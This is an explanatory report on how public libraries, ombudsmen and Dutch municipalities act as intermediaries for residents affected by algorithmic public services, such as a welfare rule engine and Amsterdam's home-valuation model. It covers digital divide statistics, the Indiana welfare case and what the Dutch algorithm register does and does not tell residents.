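# Libraries, ombudsmen and city governments as intermediaries between residents and AI systems

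## What does it mean for a local institution to stand between residents and AI?

Local governments do much of their business with the public through software, which helps officials assess benefit claims, value homes, place pupils in schools and answer questions. Some of these programs are artificial intelligence (AI) and many are older and simpler, but either kind can go badly wrong. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority used an algorithm to help identify childcare benefit recipients who might be committing fraud. It flagged people with a second nationality more often than others, and thousands of families ended up with debts they could not pay. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

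Residents who encounter AI systems seldom have the time or knowledge to deal with them alone. An intermediary is a person or institution that helps them. Three local institutions are obvious candidates because they already deal with the public: the library, the ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints about public authorities and usually recommends remedies rather than ordering them) and the city government. The help each can offer depends on what the resident needs.

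A woman loses her job and applies to her city for welfare. A caseworker runs her details through a program that checks claims against the welfare rules. The program returns "not eligible" because a government database still lists her former partner at her address. The caseworker sees no reason to doubt the result and signs a letter refusing the claim. The letter cites an article of law and a deadline for objections, but does not mention the program or the partner.

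A resident whose claim has been refused needs to know that a program had a part in the refusal, which facts it used, and which of them led to the refusal. Without that, she can only protest that the outcome is unfair. She then needs to get the address corrected, lodge an objection, complain if nobody answers, and perhaps go to court, all on time and in the right order. Finally, she needs to get the money from the service that pays it, which requires an online form, a login and uploaded bank statements. Any of these may stop her even when she is legally entitled to the money.

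A local institution can help a resident deal with AI in three ways. It can help her understand what a system is, whether it was used in her case and what it did there. It can help her get into and use a service that runs on such a system, so that she receives what the service offers. It can also help her contest a decision, or the system behind it, by objection, complaint or lawsuit.

An institution can help residents deal with an AI system without helping them understand or challenge its decisions. A library volunteer can guide a claimant through a form without either of them knowing that a program will read it. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), the AI Now Institute, a research group, reported on states that failed to notify people of algorithmic decisions, explained the decisions poorly or gave too little information about how to appeal. Fixing all three problems would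 not be enough, because people who understand a decision and can formally appeal it may still find the appeal process badly inadequate. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) argues this from research on social media platforms, most of which let users appeal the removal of a post. The comparison is loose because a welfare office owes people more procedure than a platform does, but it is reason enough not to treat an explanation as a remedy.

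### What kind of software did she meet?

The claimant is invented, but her case closely resembles a real one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, examines Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city consult when they decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola is a rule engine built by a private contractor. Its makers encoded the written welfare rules, legal experts checked the encoding, and the software applies the rules to each applicant's data. The city is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from its builder. In its algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms it uses, the city states that Avola makes no decisions and that the caseworker has the final say.

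People tend to confuse the question of whether Avola is AI with the question of whether it really decides nothing, but answering one does not answer the other.

An AI system is software that infers from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or text. For example, developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled, and it learns which features indicate spam. In rule-based software, a person writes the rule, such as that an applicant with savings above a certain sum does not qualify, and the program applies it.

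The legal boundary is less clear. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI systems, so its scope depends on how that term is defined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, as well as some software that learns from data but performs no better than a basic statistical rule. They include expert systems, which reason towards a conclusion from knowledge that specialists have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. Avola could fall on either side. People wrote its rules, which suggests it is excluded, but it combines legal rules to reach a conclusion about a new applicant, much as an expert system would. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

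The legal label probably matters less to the claimant than what she can ask for. If written rules produced the refusal, someone can in principle identify the rule and the fact that triggered it. There may be no single rule if the refusal came from a model trained on past claims, so she would have to ask about the training data and the error rate instead.

The other question is how much of the decision the official makes. Decision support is software that advises an official, who formally makes the decision. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Both fixed-rule software and trained models can be used either way. Fixed rules can issue a fine without anyone checking it, while a sophisticated trained model might only add a note to a caseworker's file.

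The trouble lies in the word "meaningful". According to the European Commission, a recommendation becomes a decision once somebody arranges for it to take effect automatically, and a caseworker who approves whatever appears on the screen comes close to that. A legal adviser who took part in the Delft study pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers work. They may be short of time, and a caseworker who departs from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check, whereas agreeing takes no effort. De Troya and colleagues add that caseworkers might trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law, and so miss an error caused by out-of-date records, much as in the claimant's case. The researchers built these scenarios from documents, interviews and workshops with eight people: four city staff, two from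 ombudsmen's offices and two from civil society groups. They did not observe caseworkers at work. The scenarios therefore make it plausible that decision support turns into decision-making, but do not establish how often this happens.

The claimant can't see any of this. She sent in a form and got back a letter with a caseworker's name on it. She would have got the same letter if the caseworker had worked alone, consulted fixed rules, consulted a trained model, or clicked through the result without reading it, yet her legal rights depend partly on which of these happened. If she looked in the register, she would find "decision support", which might be less accurate on busy days, when the caseworker has less time to check the result.

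### What each institution can do for her

In the Netherlands the three institutions compare as follows.

| Institution | Who pays | Whom it answers to | What it may demand from a deployer | What residents usually come for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public library | Mainly the municipality | The municipality | Nothing | Books and reading, courses, help with forms |
| Ombudsman | The municipality, for its own ombudsman or for the national one | The council or parliament, through a yearly report; no instructions | Information, documents, attendance in person, access to premises | Complaints about how an authority treated them |
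| Municipal body, such as a welfare office, complaints desk or register team | The municipality | The aldermen, and through them the council | Its own files, and changes from its supplier | Benefits, permits, first complaints |

Of the three institutions, libraries are the easiest to walk into and have the least power. *De nieuwe bieb* (Dutch Social and Economic Council, 2026) describes how people now come to read to a child, get help with a tax return or take a course. Dutch law gives libraries five functions: making knowledge available, offering education, promoting reading, hosting debate, and introducing people to the arts. A librarian can fairly easily fit a lesson on algorithms or an afternoon of help with a welfare form into the education function, but none of the five would authorize her to request a document from the welfare office.

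Libraries also depend heavily on the city. The Dutch government puts municipal spending on them at about €490 million a year in the explanatory memorandum to a library bill, *Wijziging van de Wet stelsel openbare bibliotheekvoorzieningen* (Tweede Kamer, the lower house, 2026), and notes that municipalities are free to choose how they meet their responsibility. Some have no library. The number of branches fell from 843 to 744 between 2012 and 2021. The bill would oblige every municipality to keep at least one full library, with staff and a physical collection, but a Tweede Kamer committee was still examining it in the spring of 2026. American libraries are similarly dependent on local money, which made up 86% of their revenue in 2018, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Public Library Revenue, Expenditures, and Funding Sources*.

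An ombudsman, by contrast, has few visitors but strong powers. Dutch municipalities may appoint their own or rely on the National Ombudsman, and over three quarters rely on the National Ombudsman, according to Raadsleden.nl's guide for councillors, *De ombudsman als hulptroep van de gemeenteraad*. The powers come from the *Wet extern klachtrecht*, a 2005 act published in the Staatsblad, the official gazette. An ombudsman can require officials, former officials and witnesses to give information and to appear in person. They can also set a deadline for handing over documents, bring in experts, and enter any premises except a home whose occupant objects. Officials may refuse for weighty reasons, but the ombudsman decides whether those reasons are sufficient. The duty to produce documents also covers papers held by others, who on a plain reading would include a software supplier.

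The ombudsman cannot give the claimant her money. An inquiry ends in a report and perhaps a recommendation, and an authority that rejects the recommendation need only explain why. The refusal of a welfare claim is also a formal decision, open to objection and then to appeal in court. Under the 2005 act, an ombudsman need not investigate conduct that a resident can object to, and may not investigate conduct that she can take to court. The ombudsman must direct her to the right procedure and forward her letter. General policy is also excluded. The ombudsman's job is to examine how the city treated her, such as whether anyone explained the refusal, listened to her or answered at all. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman in England has a similar job. It investigates maladministration and service failure and may suggest a remedy where a fault has caused injustice, as it explains in *North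 Norfolk District Council (21 014 358)*.

Individual complaints may no longer be the centre of an ombudsman's work, however. Çapkurt and Verhey, legal scholars at Leiden University, describe the Dutch ombudsman as having become a general intermediary between government and society. The statute allows for this, because an ombudsman may open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. When a program has affected thousands of claims, that power may be more useful than handling complaints one by one.

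The third institution is the city itself, meaning the offices a resident deals with and the staff behind them. Only they can change the outcome. In the city that uses Avola, one official, the product owner, commissions the software and manages its upkeep. Other staff maintain the register and assess the risks. They report to the aldermen, who approve or reject a system before it goes into use and who answer to the council. If the address in the database is wrong, someone at the city can correct it, reverse the refusal and ask the contractor to make sure the program catches the next such case.

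This division of roles is awkward for the claimant. The library can help her apply again but cannot find out why her application failed. The ombudsman can find out why but has no authority to overturn the result. The city can do everything she needs, but it is also the institution that turned her down.

### The city on both sides of the counter

A city often both deploys an AI system and is the place a resident goes for help with it. This is partly a strength, because the city has the resident's data, knows the rules and may notice an entitlement the resident has missed. On 29 September 2026 the Dutch lower house approved a law that allows municipalities to use personal data, and to exchange information with the tax authority and others, to alert residents to welfare or other support they may be entitled to, as Enneking (2026) reported in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening*.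 But a resident could receive a refusal from one city department and an encouraging letter from another, perhaps based on the same faulty record.

The double role works against her when she wants to contest the result. Dutch law normally requires her to complain to the authority itself before an ombudsman will take up her case. In the city that uses Avola, staff told de Troya and colleagues that a complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may well have relied on the program in the first place. Even in good faith, a caseworker who trusted the result the first time has little reason to distrust it the second time. If nobody collects the complaints, nobody will notice that forty people had the same problem with their address.

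The Delft researchers point out that people without technical or legal training can usually tell that they have suffered an injustice, but often need such training to prove it. Third parties can supply that expertise, which is the main argument for bringing in someone from outside. Civil society groups do some of this work, but they have no formal authority over a city and must persuade those who do.

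The ombudsman and the library are only partly independent of the city, which pays for both. Dutch law protects the ombudsman fairly well. The council appoints a municipal ombudsman for six years and cannot give instructions, either in general or on a single case. The ombudsman's staff answer only to the ombudsman, and nobody involved in the disputed conduct may work on the inquiry. Yet the council also sets the ombudsman's pay, and can dismiss an ombudsman who, in its judgement, has seriously damaged its trust. Libraries have less protection. The law lists independence among their public values, but the city controls most of a library's budget, which gives it leverage over work it dislikes. Some libraries are part of the municipal organisation and so are not legally separate from the city.

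Sometimes the closeness between an ombudsman and the city government is physical. In the Municipality of West Maas en Waal, which has its own ombudsman, residents can write by email or by post, but letters go to City Hall, where the complaints coordinator passes them on. This doesn't affect the ombudsman's legal independence, but a claimant who has just received a refusal from City Hall may not see the ombudsman as independent.

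## Which residents need help with AI-driven services, and what kind?

The woman whose welfare claim the city refused had at least managed to submit it. Other residents never do, because they have no computer, cannot log in or give up halfway through the form. Researchers call this inequality the digital divide and commonly distinguish three levels: access to digital technology, the skill to use it, and the benefit people get from it. Statisticians measure access well and skills roughly, but benefit, which matters most to someone who needs money, is the hardest to measure.

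### Who can get online

In 2025, 94% of people in the European Union had used the internet within the previous three months and 4% had stayed offline all year, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026). More than 99% of people in Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands are online, while about one in ten people in Croatia, Greece and Portugal have never used the internet.

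Those percentages cover people aged 16 to 74, so they leave out the oldest people, who have the most trouble. In France, 49% of people aged 75 and over do not use the internet and another 33% lack basic digital skills, according to Guilloton's *One in three people lack digital skills* (2026), a study for the French statistics office.

Disabled people are also less likely to be online. In 2024, 82.3% of people with severe disabilities used the internet, compared with 95.2% of people with none, according to Eurostat data reported in Agence Europe's *According to Eurostat, internet use varies according to degree of disability* (2025). Older people are more often disabled, but age can't explain the whole gap, because it also appears within age groups. Among people aged 55 to 74, 70.8% of those with severe disabilities used the internet, compared with 84.3% of those without disabilities, according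 to Luxtoday's *People with disabilities are less likely to use the internet*. The gap is nearly as wide among people aged 16 to 24 (87.4% compared with 98.7%).

In the United States, home internet access differs most by income. In 2025, 54% of people in households earning less than $30,000 a year had broadband at home, against 94% of those with six-figure incomes, according to Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet*. Pew Research Center surveyed American adults between February and June 2025 and found that 34% of those in the lowest income group had a smartphone but no home broadband, compared with 4% of those earning $100,000 or more. Adults under 30 were more likely to be in this position (27%) than those aged 65 and over (17%), so a help service designed only for pensioners would miss many people. Statisticians count people with only a phone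 as online, and a phone is good enough for checking opening hours, but filling in a long benefit form and attaching several months of bank statements is much harder on a small screen.

Many public services also require a login. Eurostat reports that in 2025, 46% of people in the EU used an electronic identity (eID) to access public authorities' services, while 18% had no eID and 7% did not know eIDs existed. Including private services, use ranged from 10% in Romania to 95% in the Netherlands and 99% in Denmark. Once nearly everyone has an eID, an authority can make it the normal way to access services, which may leave fewer alternatives for the 5% of Dutch residents who do not use one.

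### Who has the skills

In 2025, 40% of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The EU aims for 80% of people to have them by 2030, but on current trends only 68% will by then, and the EU won't reach 80% until 2037, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026).

Eurostat measures digital skills by asking people what they have done online, not by testing them. It covers five areas: finding information, communicating, creating content, staying safe and solving problems. Under the method described in Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024), anyone who has done at least one thing in each area is counted as having at least basic skills. Someone who writes emails all day but has never done anything to protect her data therefore falls below the basic level. In France, Guilloton found that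 almost all internet users communicated well online, but that many struggled with word processors, spreadsheets and privacy settings. A person who meets the standard in all five areas may still be unable to work out why a website keeps rejecting his payslip. The measure is better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people can cope with a particular form.

In 2023, 70% of people aged 16 to 24 had at least basic digital skills, compared with 28% of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 80% among people with high formal education and 34% among those with little or none. By 2025 the share among the youngest group had risen to almost three quarters, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026). Little formal education need not lead to poor digital skills, since the gap between people with high and low education was 66 percentage points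 in Portugal but only 14 in Finland and 12 in Estonia.

The Netherlands has the best digital skills figures in the EU. In 2025, 84% of people there had at least basic skills and 56% had more than basic skills, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Dutch firms in top three in EU for digitalisation*. At the 84% rate, a city with 100,000 residents aged 16 to 74 would still have 16,000 without basic digital skills, not counting anyone older.

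Skilled people need help too. About a quarter of people in the EU had difficulty using the internet in 2025, and roughly four in ten of those asked somebody for help. The share with difficulties was 63% in Ireland and 53% in Sweden, both countries with above-average skills. People who do more online may have more problems, or they may be more willing to report them.

Much of the existing training misses the people who need it most. EU governments have committed about €24 billion to basic digital skills, but the European Commission found that they deliver most of the training through schools and workplaces. Older people, people with little education and people in rural areas have the weakest skills and the least contact with either. Libraries are an obvious place to offer courses and technology help instead, because people don't have to be pupils or employees to use them. The Commission also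 notes that the EU set its target for basic digital skills before generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) came into wide use. Someone might therefore meet Eurostat's definition of basic skills and still not know how far to trust a chatbot's answer about housing benefit.

### Who gets what they came for

People can be online and still gain little from it. *The digital divide in later life* (Romano, 2026) summarises research showing that Europeans aged 65 to 74 have caught up considerably in internet use but mostly go online to communicate and look things up. Few of them bank, study or take part in civic life online. In 2025, 37% of EU internet users aged 65 to 74 obtained information from public authorities' websites, compared with 50% of those aged 25 to 64.

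In these figures, a visit to a welfare office's website counts the same whether the visitor got a benefit or gave up on the second page. They also don't show discrimination by officials, which tablets and training courses would not fix. In 2024, 9.4% of disabled people in the EU reported discrimination in their contacts with administrative offices or public services, compared with 4.0% of others, according to The Brussels Times' *Disabled people twice as likely to face discrimination in daily EU life*.

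Scholars of public administration use the idea of administrative burden to explain why people miss out on money they are entitled to. The burden is the time, learning and stress it takes to deal with an authority. An applicant has to find out that a benefit exists and whether she qualifies, collect the documents, meet the deadline, and put up with the worry of waiting and the embarrassment of asking. A good digital service can reduce all of this by being available at night and filling in what the authority already knows, but a bad one gives the applicant work that a caseworker used to do. Each task may be small, but an applicant who misses one can lose the entire benefit, and people who are ill, poor or short of time are the most likely to miss one.

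From 2007 the American state of Indiana handed the processing of welfare applications in about two thirds of its counties to the technology company IBM, whose call centres and online forms replaced dealings with a local caseworker. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compared these counties with the rest. They found that a year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They attributed the differences between programmes largely to recertification, the periodic check that a recipient still qualifies, which takes more effort in some programmes than in others. Enrolment fell more in counties with more poverty.

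Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009, so these losses reflect poor management as well as digitization, and the software was not AI in the modern sense. Still, the case shows that people can lose benefits without anyone deciding that they should. A better algorithm for judging claims would not have helped people who dropped out before their claims were judged.

### Who uses AI, and who knows that an authority uses it

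Most statistics on AI cover tools that people choose to use. About a third of people in the EU used generative AI in 2025. Among internet users, 65% of those aged 16 to 24 used it, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Most non-users saw no need for it. Only 8% of the population gave lack of knowledge as their reason, and 5% did not know that such tools existed. In France, where 37% of people used AI, Guilloton found that its use remained limited to people who already had digital skills.

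Eurostat's figure of 25% for private use of generative AI is a safer estimate for residents as a whole than the European Commission's figure of 59% of Europeans using AI tools in their personal lives. The 59% figure covers AI tools in general and comes from a study of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at work, which probably surveyed workers and not the whole population.

Neither number measures how many people are affected by AI that somebody else uses. A pensioner who has never been online can still live in a house that a city values with a statistical model, and he may not know it. In a survey of about 3,500 UK residents, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, nearly everyone had heard of driverless cars, but fewer than one in five had heard of AI being used to assess whether people qualify for welfare. Driverless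 cars are easier to notice than welfare software, which only staff see.

A Finnish consultation on AI in public services gives a fuller picture of what people want to know and whom they trust. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, ran it with the consultancy Reaktor in September 2025. It invited people through letters, advertising, events, emails and social media to an online platform called Voxit, where they could agree or disagree with short statements, skip them, or propose their own. A total of 6,429 people voted on 194 statements, most of which participants had written.

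The platform groups people by how they vote. It placed about 59% of participants in a cautious group, which wanted to go slowly and stressed risk and privacy, and 13.5% in a group favourable to AI. The remaining 27% voted on too few statements to be classified, so they should not be read as neutral. The proportions depend heavily on the method. When a data analyst grouped the same votes differently, 38% were classed as optimists, 38% as sceptics, and 24% as people who use AI themselves but want strong rules for it. Sitra advises caution about these shares. The votes on individual statements are probably more informative than either set of labels.

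The participants largely agreed on some points. Of the 2,327 who voted on the question, 88% rejected the idea that they did not need to know whether a human or a machine had made a decision about them. Large majorities in both groups wanted a human to be responsible for a system's mistakes. The groups disagreed more about letting AI combine sensitive information about a family, such as its health, housing and finances, so that services could offer support earlier. In the favourable group, 57% would allow this, compared with 10% in the cautious group. Dutch municipalities may meet the same reluctance if they begin using personal data to alert residents to unclaimed support, as the lower house voted to allow in September 2026.

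The two groups had similar backgrounds but differed in how much they used AI. In the cautious group 66% said they rarely or never used it, compared with 27% in the favourable group. Sitra tentatively suggests that helping people to try AI could make more of them favourable. That may be right, but people who distrust AI have a good reason not to use it, and a single round of voting is not enough to tell which came first. The organisers did not define AI closely, so many participants may have been thinking of chatbots. A person can like a chatbot and still object to a program that checks her benefit claim.

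The consultation cannot show what offline residents think, because the participants selected themselves. Researchers running a random survey choose whom to ask and try to reach them by phone, by post or in person, whereas participants in this consultation had to hear about it, go online, and care enough about AI to vote. They tended to be well educated and to live in cities. Even in Finland, one of the EU's most digitally skilled countries, only 16% of people took part in any online consultation or vote on civic or political issues in 2025, according to Eurostat.

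Recruiting more participants in the same way would not solve this, because they would still include nobody who stays offline. Analysts can give extra weight to underrepresented groups, such as older people, but a 70-year-old who votes on statements about AI is a poor substitute for a 70-year-old who has never owned a computer. The direction of the error is also unclear. Offline residents might be warier of AI than the cautious group, or they might care less about the software than about whether they can still speak to someone at a counter. Sitra did not set out to represent the whole population, so this is more a limit on how others may use the results than a flaw in the exercise.

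The results are stronger evidence about awareness. Participants repeatedly said they did not know what public services use AI for, what the law allows or what rights they have. Many were highly educated, and all were interested enough in the subject to join a discussion about it, so less interested residents are unlikely to know either.

### A missing login and a missing explanation

Residents who lack a device or a skill need practical help, such as a computer with a scanner, someone to sit beside them while they apply for an eID, or a counter that accepts paper forms. They usually know they need help because they can see they are stuck. Those who find it can often solve the immediate problem in an afternoon, though Indiana's experience with recertification suggests that many will have to come back when the next check is due.

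The need for help is harder to notice when a resident has good digital skills but does not know that software was involved in a decision. An accountant who does everything online might receive a valuation of her home that looks a little high. Statistics on the digital divide would count her among those who need no help. She could search the city's website competently, but nothing in the letter gives her a reason to suspect that a model produced the figure. A course on using the internet would not help her. Like the woman whose welfare claim the city refused, she needs an explanation from the authority of what part the software played. Participants in the Finnish consultation similarly asked for clear signs within systems and decisions that an authority is using AI.

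Help for one of these residents can be useless to the other. If the city puts its explanation behind a login, only the accountant can read it, because the pensioner has no eID. If a volunteer helps the pensioner apply and he is refused, he will know as little about the reasons as the accountant does and be less able to look for them. He needs practical help first, and then an explanation on paper or from a person.

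## What does a city algorithm register tell a resident?

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public algorithm registers, on a platform from the Finnish company Saidot, so that anyone could look up what software each city was using. A city could instead write to residents individually, for example to tell them that a model valued their home or that a program checked their welfare claim. Amsterdam's register began with three entries and Helsinki's with five, although the two cities had more than thirty AI projects between them.

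*Public AI Registers*, a white paper by Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), explains the thinking behind the registers. Haataja ran Saidot, and the other two worked for Amsterdam and Helsinki. In November 2019 the cities had agreed to look for more humane and democratic ways of using the internet, and they wanted shared terms for explaining AI to residents. According to the white paper, everyone should be able to find understandable, up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives and the grounds for algorithmic decisions, comment on it, and contest how a system works. For highly automated systems with a large effect on individuals, the city should also be able to explain the reasons for a specific outcome, in the register or in some other way.

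The registers were also meant to make government teams document their systems and publish the results. Many teams had never written down what their systems did, or had kept the documents to themselves. Haataja and colleagues urged other governments to adopt registers, and Saidot stood to gain if they did, but the paper described a register as a first step that was not expected to fix a biased or harmful system.

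### How a system gets into the register

Helsinki still runs its own register and invites residents to send feedback on the systems in it, according to City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register*. Amsterdam merged its register into the national Algorithm Register on 1 January 2025, which cut its management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The national register dates from December 2022 and belongs to the interior ministry. An Amsterdam resident now searches the same site as someone in Groningen, and Amsterdam's staff follow the national procedure.

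The organisation that uses a system decides whether the system belongs in the register. Staff list their software and sort it into three categories: high-risk AI systems as defined in the EU's AI Act, impactful algorithms, and other algorithms. Impactful algorithms include those with direct legal effects on people, according to *IAMA* (2026), a Dutch guide to assessing an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights. They need not be AI, so a rule engine such as Avola can be in the register regardless of whether a court would consider it AI under the AI Act. An organisation can also conclude that it has nothing to register. For example, the health ministry told the Tweede Kamer that several of its advisory bodies, including the Council for Public Health and Society, used no algorithms within the register's scope.

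The categories leave room for judgement. The Algorithm Register's page for Amsterdam's home-valuation model, *Valuing WOZ properties Amsterdam*, lists five similar entries. All six models help to set the official value of people's property, but the editors of four entries, including Amsterdam's, classed their models as impactful, and the editors of the other two chose the lowest category, "other algorithms". Ministries have given priority to high-risk and impactful systems, so a system in that category may wait longer for an entry or never get one.

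Organisations seem most likely to overlook bought software when they register algorithms. The national audit service found that five of the ten national bodies it studied had no process for registering bought algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. The audit did not cover municipalities, but they often use suppliers' software and could easily have the same problem. The interior ministry's instructions for the register, MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), indicate that the user should register it. Each entry covers a single organisation that uses the algorithm, so a program used by fifty municipalities needs fifty entries.

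An editor at the organisation then writes the entry in a web form. Since February 2024 the editor has been able to start from a template. The first nine templates came from suppliers that sell mainly to municipalities, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). Templates save work, and the supplier may well know the program better than anyone at city hall, but a resident reading such an entry may be reading the seller's description of its own product.

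The same organisation checks the text. Entries go online as soon as its editor releases them, without separate approval from the interior ministry. Some bodies have added their own checks. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, for example, told the Tweede Kamer that it sets quality requirements for every entry, because poor entries do little to help people understand how the government uses algorithms. Amsterdam has tools for checking a system's privacy, bias and legality before the city uses it, but these tools don't cover how well the entry describes the system.

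An entry can mark a system as "in development", "in use" or "out of use", and can give the month in which the organisation stopped using it. Organisations do not have to list systems that are in development or retired, though some do. The Algorithm Register still has an entry, marked "out of use", for a model that Amsterdam began developing in 2020 to help detect illegal subletting of social housing. A tenant can therefore at least find out that the model existed.

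Each entry also carries the date of its last change, meaning the last edit to its text. The model itself may have changed earlier, later or not at all. Amsterdam's editors changed the home-valuation entry and several others on the morning of 10 September 2025, which looks more like a tidying-up of the register than a set of software updates.

### What the form asks for

Besides the Dutch form, there is a common standard that Eurocities, a network of European cities, worked on with Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia. It built on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers and was meant for other cities to use straight away, without paying to develop their own. In January 2023 Barcelona announced that people would be able to look up the data used to train a system, the legal framework and the human supervision (Ajuntament de Barcelona, *A transparent and ethical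 municipal register for algorithms to improve public services*, 2023).

The ministry's instructions and Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) overlap a great deal, but they differ in which information gets its own field.

| What a resident might ask | Dutch national standard | Eurocities standard |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the developers train it on? | No separate field; one "data" field covers both the data it uses and the data used to build it | Separate field for training data |
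| Could the data be biased? | No separate field; editors may discuss discrimination under risk management | Separate field for data bias |
| What does a human do? | Field for human intervention, where editors should also state if there is none | Field for human intervention |
| Does anyone monitor how well it works? | No separate field; editors may describe monitoring under risk management | Field for performance monitoring |
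| How do I object? | No field; only a contact address for questions | Field for the objection procedure |

A Dutch editor can still mention objections. The ministry does so in its instructions, using the example of a car that scans parked vehicles. It suggests that a city can justify a higher risk of wrong fines partly because drivers can always object. But it presents this as a reason for using the system, not as guidance for a driver who has just been fined.

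Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared registers and inventories by whether they had fields for 23 kinds of information. Only the American federal inventory had a field for appeals. The Dutch register was one of two with fields for risks and one of two with fields for the legal basis, so it covers more than most. The American inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but on average agencies had filled in only 55% of its fields.

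Dutch editors cannot publish an entry without a name, a short description, the organisation, the status, a contact address and the category. They could fill in all six honestly without explaining how the system works. The ministry encourages them to complete the rest but cannot insist, because no law requires it. For some blank fields, the site displays "field not filled in". Others disappear, including the one for explaining why the organisation did not carry out an impact assessment, a written study of a system's risks. A resident who does not know the form cannot tell that the explanation is missing.

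The ministry wants editors to write the main fields in language that an intermediate learner of Dutch can follow, except for the field on how the system works technically, which is for experts. Editors should also use that field to state whether the system learns from data, because the ministry dropped the separate field for this when it settled on the current version. The welfare claimant needs this fact to know what to ask about her refusal, but she has to look for it in the field she is least likely to understand.

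### What the accountant finds

If the accountant lives in Amsterdam and thinks of searching the register, she can find the entry on home valuation. The city values every property each year under the Dutch property valuation act (WOZ). The top of the page has a one-sentence description, the category ("impactful"), the status ("in use") and the date of the last change. A starting date of July 2022 and an email address appear lower down.

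The field on goal and impact is the most useful. The city values all real estate with a statistical model that its appraisers use, maintain and check. It uses the resulting value to set some municipal taxes, such as property tax, and the national tax office uses the value too. A national regulator, the Valuation Chamber, supervises the method. From this field, the resident learns that a model helped produce the figure, which the letter did not mention.

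The rest of the entry gives little detail. Under "considerations", the ministry asks the organisation for the system's advantages and drawbacks and the alternatives it considered. Amsterdam instead lists some questions, such as which data affect the value, and refers her to a separate accountability document for the answers. The fields on human intervention and risk management only refer her to the same document. She knows from the earlier field that appraisers check the model, but she can't tell whether any of them looked at her home.

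Under "impact assessment" she learns that the city carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which examines risks to personal data, but she finds no link to the results. Under "data" the city explains that a home's value combined with its address is personal data, that the model processes no other personal data, and that the algorithm is part of a supplier's application. The city does not name the supplier or explain how the model works. The only indication of a legal basis is a remark that the city has a statutory duty to value property.

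Referring people to one document is sensible because the city has only one text to keep up to date. But it defeats much of the purpose of a standard form, because a resident cannot skim the entry for answers or easily compare it with another city's. Unless she is very patient, she will stop at the second referral.

She can read the accountability document and write to the email address to ask about the model by name, but she does not learn from the entry how to object or by when. Another municipality explains that residents can object to the value and that an individual reassessment always follows. Nijmegen tells residents that they can view the assessment report for their own property on its website, and that the Valuation Chamber must give permission before the city sets the final values. Both use the same national form as Amsterdam, so the difference comes from what the editors chose to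 write. The register's general *Frequently Asked Questions* page has a question on where to file a complaint or appeal, but she would have to leave the entry to look for it.

The entry names the regulator, the Valuation Chamber (Waarderingskamer), but does not link to its two inspections of Amsterdam's work, which contain some of the most useful material. The inspections took place within a few months of each other. *Onderzoek uitvoering WOZ-proces Amsterdam* (2025) examines, among other things, how well the city handles objections, and *Onderzoek kwaliteit taxaties Amsterdam* (2026) examines whether the property data and the valuation process were good enough for the city to announce the new values. The entry also leaves out the valuation's effect on ground rent. According to another Amsterdam entry, the city bases ground rent on the value of the land under a leasehold home, which it works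 out using a percentage of the WOZ value. If the resident leases her land, a figure that is too high could raise her ground rent as well as her tax.

Even a complete entry would not tell her why her home got the value it did, because it describes the system and is the same for every homeowner in the city. To check her own valuation, she needs to know what the city has recorded about her home, such as its floor area, and which sales it used for comparison. Nijmegen's report on each property is much closer to the explanation of specific outcomes that Haataja and colleagues had in mind. The welfare claimant has the same problem, since an entry on Avola could describe perfectly how the program applies the rules without showing that it listed her former partner at her address.

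### How many entries there are, and whether anyone has to write them

On 5 June 2026 the national register held 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,421 in April and 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Das and Guha counted 1,507 Dutch entries when they collected their data in the summer. The ministry is aiming for 1,600 in 2026 and should reach that number if organisations keep publishing at the same pace.

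Amsterdam had 69 entries in June, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. Most other municipalities that had published anything had fewer than ten. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. These numbers probably reflect how much effort a municipality has put into its entries more than how much software it uses, since the small municipality of Asten had 13 and Eindhoven had six. A resident who finds no entries for her town can't conclude that it uses no algorithms.

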